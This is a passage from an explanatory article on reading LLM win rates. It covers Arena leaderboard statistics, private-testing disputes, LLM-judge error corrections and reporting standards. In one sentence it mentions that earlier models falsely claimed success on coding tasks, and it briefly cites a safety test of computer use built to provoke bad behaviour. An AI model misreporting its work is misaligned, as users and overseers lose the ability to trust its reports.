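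A technical subject isn't enough to separate the leading models. Carbon led the second-placed model by only one point on software and IT prompts, which supplied 3.09 million of the votes in November 2026 (Arena, 2026). This category includes both easy and hard questions, so the result is compatible with the explanation, but it shows that difficulty matters more than subject.

Careless voting would also push win rates towards 50 percent, but it can't account for most of the bunching. Carbon's expected win rate against Granite is 78 percent, so at most 44 percent of votes between the two could be coin flips, and that would require every attentive voter to prefer Carbon. If 44 percent of votes across the whole site were coin flips, the leaders would still be close after those votes were removed. Carbon's win rate would rise from 55 to 59 percent against the fifteenth-placed model, and from 51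 to 52 percent against the second-placed model.

Another possible cause is that developers train their models to please the same voters. The site shares conversations with developers, and a model trained on them may write the way Arena voters like. This would narrow the gaps in text ratings even if the models differed considerably in other ways.

### One vote per prompt

Each prompt on Arena normally gets one vote, from the person who wrote it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, which describes a set of 128,287 Arena comparisons, reports that prompts are "almost never reused across pairs" of models. The votes are therefore enough to estimate a win rate, but not how often people agree with each other or the agreement ceiling.

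Carbon's expected 60 percent win rate against DeepSeek-V4-Pro could mean that voters split 60/40 on every prompt, or that they all prefer Carbon on 60 percent of prompts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the rest. More votes of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show which is true.

Ratings for separate categories partly answer this by showing whether the win rate changes with the kind of prompt. Arena divides web development into seven categories and finds that models rank differently across them. But category averages don't show most of the variation between prompts. If Opus 4.5 beat Grok 4.1 on 65 percent of expert prompts and 49 percent of all others, with no further variation, the difference would raise human-human agreement by only about a quarter of a percentage point, because expert prompts are so rare. The actual increase could be far larger if preferences also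 vary from prompt to prompt within each category.

To find out, Arena would have to show the same two answers to several people. Its video leaderboard once did something similar by letting members of a Discord chat community vote on videos that other people had requested. Arena now accepts video votes only from the person who wrote the prompt. The rule makes sense because that person knows best what the prompt meant, but it means nobody else's vote on the same videos can be compared with theirs.

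### Private testing

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that this had distorted the ratings. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and found that Meta had 27 private models on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic labs had none.

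Because only the released version gets a public rating, a developer can test many versions and release the one with the highest score. Luck affects every score, and the highest one probably reflects more good luck than most, so on average it overstates the model's quality.

Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting the same model twice. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that a 17-point difference is unsurprising when each score has a margin of about 20 points. But a developer who could publish only the higher score would benefit from that chance difference.

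The two sides disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, and at about 50 points from testing 20 in another. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that their simulation draws scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose, and that it mixes luck with real differences between versions. In its own simulation, which used real votes and identical models, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

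LMArena's figure of 11 points is plausible. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about six points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical models would be expected to score about 14 points too high by chance. Counting ties as half a win makes ratings slightly less variable, which would reduce the 14 points. An 11-point difference changes the win rate by less than two percentage points, so it hardly matters to someone choosing a chatbot. But it can matter a lot to a developer who wants a high place, because 11 points separated third place from tenth on the November 2026 text leaderboard.

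The gain from luck shrinks as new votes arrive after the release. The gain from choosing a version that voters prefer remains, and LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The programmer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first public reply ignored the incentive to game the leaderboard, and that unpublished scores hide how well developers are doing. Both arguments have some merit, because a version selected this way is better at winning Arena votes but may not be better at anything else.

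Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private models, and limiting how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. LMArena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many models as the site had room for. In September 2025, LMArena began marking the ratings of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after release. But according to its FAQ, it still adds a private model's score to the leaderboard only if the developer releases that model.

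### Unequal sampling

Arena shows some models more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that on some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3 percent. LMArena says it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

Showing a model less often makes its rating less precise but doesn't bias it. The larger concern is access to data, since a developer whose models appear more often sees more of the public's prompts. When Singh and colleagues ran three versions of a model instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

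They also tested whether training on such data helps. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena objects that an LLM judge decides the winners on ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would gain as much with human voters. The objection to the number is fair, but the prompts come from Arena and the judge's rankings correlate closely with the site's.

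Part of the dispute is over what counts as an open model. LMArena accused Singh and colleagues of undercounting open models, saying their share of the data was 40.9 percent rather than under 9 percent. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. The paper separately gives 29.7 percent for models whose developers publish the weights but not everything else. Together the two categories make up 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's figure.

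Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 models as retired. If a model leaves before newer ones arrive, its rating depends on older prompts and on indirect comparisons through the models that remain. LMArena promised to mark retired models more clearly.

### When a few votes change the leader

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes they would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination would be impossible, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings exactly.

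| Comparisons | Who judged | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Web development | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.2% |
| Search | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.2% |
| MT-bench | LLM | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball games | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |

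The two Chatbot Arena votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved it above another version of GPT-4. A vote affects a rating in proportion to how surprising the result is. Removing a loss that had a 5 percent chance raises a model's rating almost twice as much as removing a loss to an equal opponent.

Tamara Broderick, the paper's senior author, told MIT News in February 2026 that some influential votes may have been mistakes, such as misclicks. They may instead have been sincere, since people sometimes prefer a weak model's answer.

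Two votes among tens of thousands can barely move a rating, so the two versions of GPT-4 must have been practically tied, and neither deserved to be called the better model. The same thing happens in the basketball data, which involve no human preferences, when the leaders are close. MT-bench was more stable, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert raters and carefully written questions, but it also compared only six models of very different quality.

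Huang and colleagues found cases where a model held first place alone even after allowing for uncertainty, but lost its sole lead when the researchers removed a small number of votes. Margins of error don't rule this out because they describe how results might change with another random sample of votes, while the researchers deliberately chose the votes whose removal would most damage the lead.

Carbon's seven-point lead in November 2026 is harder to reverse than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4. A rough calculation with the Bradley-Terry formula suggests that reversing Carbon's lead would require removing about 1 percent of the second-placed model's votes, all of them losses to much weaker opponents.

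## How to read a win rate near 60 percent

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (February 2025) reports that human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8, 63.2 and 57.0 percent of queries in three categories. Figures like these usually mean that the new model has a small advantage on a typical answer. That reading is safe only if there were at least a few hundred separate comparisons and the judges did not favour one model for reasons unrelated to quality.

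### Published win rates

OpenAI defined its figure as the percentage of queries on which testers preferred GPT-4.5. It did not say how many testers or queries there were, whether the testers knew which model was which, or how it handled ties.

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that early users of the model in its coding tool, Claude Code, preferred it roughly 70 percent of the time to its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, and 59 percent of the time to the larger Opus 4.5. The users said that Sonnet 4.6 followed instructions better and falsely claimed success less often. Anthropic did not report the sample size, how it counted ties, or whether the test was blind. People who know they are trying a new model may expect it to be better. The comparison also left out Opus 4.6, which Anthropic recommends on the same page for tasks that need the deepest reasoning.

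At a later launch, in June 2026, Anthropic reported that in a blind test its own scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Claude Mythos 5 to those from "Opus-class models" about 80 percent of the time. The model's name could not influence the judges, but they still worked for the developer. The task was also much narrower than chat or coding, so the 80 percent is not comparable with the 59 percent.

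Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, publicly tested GPT-4.5 on X and got a very different result from his former company's. He posted answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o to five prompts, asked people to vote, and planned to hide the models' names for eight hours, according to Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*. GPT-4o won four of the five votes, as Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025) also notes. A news article, *GPT-4.5* (2025), gives the vote shares.

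| Prompt | Votes for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| A dialogue in which GPT-4.5 mocks GPT-4 | 56% |
| A stand-up routine about OpenAI | 43% |
| A new genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and mythology | 35% |
| A poem by a retired search engine | 35% |
| The to-do list of a black hole with impostor syndrome | 36% |

GPT-4.5 averaged 41 percent of the vote across the five prompts. Karpathy was surprised, because he thought its answers were better in tone, rhythm and creativity. In *On GPT-4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sided with the majority on four of the five. He also asked Claude which answers were better and which the public would prefer, and called its guesses "pretty random".

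If each poll drew many votes, the shares are good estimates of how voters' preferences were split. Two voters would then have agreed only about 53 percent of the time, and no judge could have matched individual votes more than about 61 percent of the time. A judge whose agreement with voters on such prompts looks like chance may therefore not be far below that limit.

The poll is consistent with OpenAI's figures. Karpathy chose the prompts, all of which asked for humour or creative writing, and the voters were people who saw his posts. OpenAI's testers judged a wider range of queries.

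Public tests can also mislead because of how people collect the results. VentureBeat described a website where visitors chose between unlabelled answers from GPT-5 and GPT-4o, then saw which model they had favoured. The early results came from users who posted their own outcomes on social media. People may be more likely to post surprising results, so counting those posts does not give a reliable win rate.

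### How many comparisons are enough?

For n independent comparisons without ties, a win rate w has a 95 percent margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

At a win rate of 60 percent, the 95 percent margin of error in percentage points is 96 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the interval runs from about 50 to 70 percent, so the models could be equal or the new one could be far ahead. With 1,000, it runs from 57 to 63 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons.

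A developer can calculate how many comparisons a test needs before running it. The table shows how many give an 80 percent chance of a result statistically distinguishable from 50 percent.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

Detecting a true 60 percent win rate therefore takes fairly few comparisons, while detecting the 51 percent that separates the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard takes many more. OpenAI's 56.8 percent is clearly above 50 only if it comes from more than about 200 queries. To have a good chance of telling a true 63.2 percent from a true 56.8, OpenAI would have needed around 900 queries of each kind. Without the query counts, readers can't tell whether GPT-4.5's advantage really differed between kinds of query.

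**Repeated prompts.** These calculations treat every vote as new evidence, but ten votes on one prompt are usually worth less than ten votes on ten prompts. If each prompt gets m votes, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{w(1-w)}$$

where Var(p) is how much the preference share varies between prompts. This is the same discount that applies to a panel of judges with correlated errors. Take 1,000 votes made up of ten on each of 100 prompts, with a win rate of 60 percent. They are worth 1,000 independent votes if every prompt splits 60/40, 229 if p is 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.3 on the rest, and only 100 if people are unanimous on each prompt. In the last case the interval is back to 50 to 70 percent, because all that the extra nine voters do is repeat what the first one said.

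Running an LLM judge ten times on the same answers adds even less, since most judges nearly always repeat their verdict. Votes from the same person can also be partly redundant, for example if that person always prefers short answers.

Karpathy's poll is an extreme case because it used only five prompts. If we treat those as a random sample of creative prompts, the average of 41 percent has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the models could be equal. Adding prompts would have narrowed that margin much more than adding voters.

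Selective reporting can also produce a win rate near 60 percent. Suppose two models are equally good and a developer compares them on ten kinds of task, with 100 comparisons for each. The highest of the ten win rates will average about 58 percent through luck alone. Readers therefore need to know how many win rates the developer measured, as well as how many comparisons went into the published one.

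### Ties and majority votes

Suppose a new model wins 45 comparisons, ties 25 and loses 30. Its win rate is 60 percent if the analyst drops ties and 57.5 percent if each tie counts as half a win.

Counting or dropping ties doesn't change the evidence that the lead is real, which depends on the 45 wins and 30 losses. Two equal models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so 100 comparisons are not enough here to show that one model is better. If ties are dropped, the margin of error should be based on the remaining 75 comparisons.

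A win rate can be hard to interpret when the report doesn't say how ties were counted. OpenAI defined GPT-4.5's win rate as the percentage of queries on which testers preferred it, so a tie would count the same as a loss if testers could declare one. With ties dropped, GPT-4.5's 56.8 percent would become 71 percent if 20 percent of the comparisons had been ties, and would stay the same if there had been none.

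The win rate also changes when several people judge each prompt and the analyst counts only the majority's choice, which makes a small preference look larger. If 55 percent of people prefer the new model's answer on every prompt, it wins 55 percent of individual votes but 57 percent of three-person majorities and 59 percent of five-person majorities. A report needs to make clear whether "60 percent" means 60 percent of votes or 60 percent of prompts.

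### When the judge makes mistakes

If an LLM judge produced the win rate, random mistakes pull it towards 50 percent. Suppose the judge matches the reference verdict with probability q, whichever model is better. Then

$$w_{\text{observed}} = \tfrac12 + (2q-1)\left(w_{\text{true}}-\tfrac12\right)$$

With q at 0.85, a true win rate of 60 percent shows up as 57, and an observed 60 percent implies a true 64.

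| Judge matches the reference (q) | A true 60% appears as | An observed 60% implies |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59% | 61% |
| 90% | 58% | 62.5% |
| 85% | 57% | 64% |
| 80% | 56% | 67% |
| 70% | 54% | 75% |

The formula behind this table assumes that the judge errs equally often in both directions. Many judges don't, so we can't apply the table to every published figure and conclude that new models are better than they look.

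Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction with separate error rates. It comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let q₁ be the chance that the judge picks the new model when people prefer it, and q₀ the chance that it picks the old model when people prefer that. The judge's votes for the new model are then a mixture of wins it recognised and losses it got wrong:

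$$w_{\text{observed}} = q_1\,w_{\text{true}} + (1-q_0)(1-w_{\text{true}})$$

Solving for the true win rate gives

$$w_{\text{true}} = \frac{w_{\text{observed}}+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

To use this, a developer has people label some of the comparisons the judge has decided, and estimates q₁ and q₀ from them.

A biased judge can produce a 60 percent win rate for a new model that is no better than the old one. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a judge that picks the new model 90 percent of the time when people prefer it (q₁ = 0.9) and the old model 70 percent of the time when people prefer that one (q₀ = 0.7). If people prefer each model half the time, this judge picks the new one in 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60 percent of comparisons. It also agrees with people 80 percent of the time, which would look respectable in a validation study. A judge could behave this way if the new model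 wrote longer answers and the judge rewarded length more than people do.

More comparisons make this worse, because the interval shrinks around the wrong number. Lee and colleagues simulated the same judge with 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels. The usual 95 percent interval almost never contained the true value, except at a few win rates where the two kinds of error cancelled out. Their corrected interval contained it about 95 percent of the time.

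Overall agreement still limits the error, because the judge's win rate can differ from the human one by no more than the share of comparisons on which they disagree. At 85 percent agreement, a judge win rate of 60 percent is compatible with a human win rate anywhere from 45 to 75 percent on the same comparisons. Knowing how many of the disagreements went in each direction gives the exact human win rate.

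**When people are split.** Lee and colleagues treat the human verdict as the truth and assume that people agree or have settled their differences. When votes are counted individually, even an ideal judge can report the wrong win rate. Take the set of prompts where p is 0.9 on one half and 0.3 on the other, so that the new model gets 60 percent of the votes. A judge that always names the more popular answer reaches the agreement ceiling, but it picks the new model on only half the prompts and so reports a win rate of 50 percent.

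The correction that assumes equal error rates leaves the judge's 50 percent unchanged, so this case needs the general correction. Of the 60 votes in 100 for the new model, 45 are on prompts where the judge also picks it, so q₁ is 0.75. Of the 40 votes for the old model, 35 are on prompts where the judge agrees, so q₀ is 0.875. The formula gives (0.50 + 0.875 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.875 − 1), or 60 percent, matching the votes.

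If people split 60/40 on every prompt, though, the same judge picks the new model every time. Its q₁ is 1 and its q₀ is 0, so the formula divides by zero. The judge's verdicts then contain no information about the size of the majority, which only human votes can measure.

### Correct the judge, or just use the human labels?

A developer who needs human labels to correct a judge could instead calculate the win rate from those labels and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives the more precise answer. With many labels, an unlimited number of judged comparisons and equal error rates, the condition is

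$$\frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2} < w(1-w)$$

where w is the true win rate. At 60 percent, q has to be above about 0.857. This is a demanding standard for pairwise preferences, since GPT-4 matched individual votes on MT-bench 85 percent of the time even with ties excluded, and agreement on close pairs of models is usually much lower.

Lee and colleagues measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B, a weak early model, and other models. None met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

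They also tested the correction, using GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the Arena win rates of six models with a tenth of the human votes as labels. The correction reduced the bias for all six, but the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide. Around an estimate of 60 percent, the narrowest of these would run from 51 to 69, and the widest would include 50.

The developer can use the same labels more efficiently if they come from the same mix of comparisons as the full test. The method starts with the judge's win rate on the full test and adjusts it by how far the human win rate is above or below the judge's on the labelled comparisons. If the judge's win rate for the new model is 57 percent overall, and the human win rate on the labelled comparisons is 3 points higher than the judge's, the estimate is 60 percent. Statisticians use this approach in prediction-powered inference, a family of methods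 that combine many machine predictions with a few human labels.

The table shows the margin of error for a true win rate of 60 percent with 200 human labels and as many judge verdicts as needed. With the human labels alone, the margin is ±6.8 points.

| Judge matches people (q) | Lee and colleagues' correction | Adding the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | ±3.4 | ±3.1 |
| 90% | ±5.2 | ±4.4 |
| 85% | ±7.1 | ±5.4 |
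| 80% | ±9.2 | ±6.2 |
| 70% | ±15.9 | ±7.5 |

By this calculation, adding the gap beats the human labels when q is above about 0.76. So a judge that doesn't meet Lee and colleagues' condition can still be worth using.

They prefer the other correction because it works when the labelled comparisons have a different win rate from the test. Suppose q is 0.85 and the developer reuses labels from an earlier pair of models, on which the true win rate was 75 percent. The average gap for that pair is 7.5 points instead of 3, so adding it would give an estimate of 64.5 percent when the true win rate is 60. Lee and colleagues' correction would still give 60, as long as the judge's error rates had not changed.

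That last condition often fails when the models change. Judges agree with people more often when one model is clearly better than the other, so error rates measured on such a pair are too low for a close pair. Collecting new labels on the pair in question is safer and makes both methods available.

### How big an advantage is 60 percent?

A 60 percent win rate is a small advantage on any single answer. The older model still wins four times in ten. In Thurstone's model of paired comparisons, the two models' average answer quality differs by 0.36 standard deviations, so the quality of their answers overlaps heavily.

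Over many comparisons, the same advantage makes it very likely that the better model comes out ahead.

| Independent comparisons | Chance that the better model wins more than half |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 51 | 93% |
| 101 | 98% |

After 101 comparisons, a model with a 60 percent win rate is ahead about 98 percent of the time, though on average it has won only about 61 of them. More comparisons make the ranking more certain, but they don't increase the model's small advantage on each answer. This is why a leaderboard can reliably show that one model is better even when people who try both for an afternoon can't agree.

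The 98 percent applies to comparisons drawn at random from all users and prompts, so one person's results can differ. Suppose half of all users prefer the new model's answers 75 percent of the time and the other half prefer them 45 percent of the time, which averages 60. After 101 comparisons, nearly everyone in the first group will have picked the new model more often, but only about 16 percent of the second group will have. Someone in the second group who keeps testing will correctly become more confident that the old model suits them better.

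Whether a 60 percent win rate is worth paying for depends on the price. Willison listed GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Paying 15 to 30 times as much for an answer that people prefer six times in ten makes sense when the answer matters a lot and the total bill is small. It probably doesn't make sense for a company that generates millions of routine replies.

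### What the win rate leaves out

A win rate doesn't show how much better a model's answers are, because a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one. If a new model avoids a bad mistake that the old model makes on one prompt in five, and people choose at random on the rest, it wins 20 + 40 = 60 percent of the votes. A model whose answers only read slightly more smoothly could also win 60 percent.

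GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o much more on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, than its win rate of 57 to 63 percent might suggest. It gave false answers 37.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.8 percent for GPT-4o, a reduction of two-fifths. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately difficult, so this advantage would show up less often in everyday queries. When GPT-4.5 was more accurate, a tester who did not check the facts might not have noticed.

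An average win rate doesn't show whether the gain is spread evenly across prompts. Someone choosing a model for one purpose would therefore learn more from 200 comparisons on their own prompts than from a much larger general test.

Win rates barely change when a model makes fewer rare but serious errors. Suppose a new model cuts the rate of dangerous errors from 2 percent of answers to 0.2 percent and is otherwise equal to the old one. Even if voters notice every error and always vote against it, the new model's win rate rises only from 50 to 50.9 percent. Detecting a change that small takes around 24,000 comparisons, while checking roughly 500 answers from each model for dangerous errors would reveal the same improvement.

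A tenfold increase in dangerous errors would also barely change the win rate. If they rose from 0.2 to 2 percent, a model that would have won 61 percent of comparisons would still win about 60, and people could prefer it even though using it left them worse off.

Developers therefore need to measure failures separately, and some do. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model failed 2.4 percent of the time on a safety test of computer use, against 22.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI picked the tasks to provoke bad behaviour, so neither figure is the failure rate in normal use, but a preference vote could not have shown the difference between them.

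### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a win rate properly if the report gives:

- the numbers of wins, ties and losses, so that readers can apply whichever tie rule they want
- how many different prompts there were, where they came from, and how many votes each received
- who the raters were, who employed them, and whether they knew which model wrote each answer
- the exact versions and settings of both models, including how much each could reason before answering
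- a margin of error that allows for repeated prompts and repeated raters
- how often two people agreed on the same pair of answers
- every kind of task tested, including those on which the new model lost
- rates of serious failure, measured separately.

If an LLM was the judge, the report should also name it, give its instructions and explain how the evaluation handled the order of the answers. The report should compare the judge with people on the same two models, and give the judge's accuracy separately for comparisons where people preferred the new model and where they preferred the old one, because a single agreement rate is not enough to correct the win rate.

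Most of this fits in a few lines, as in this invented example: "Fifty paid raters, who did not know the models' names, compared answers to 500 prompts sampled from ordinary chats, with one vote per prompt. The new model won 255, tied 90 and lost 155. Its win rate is 60 percent if each tie counts as half a win (95 percent interval 56 to 64) and 62 percent without ties."
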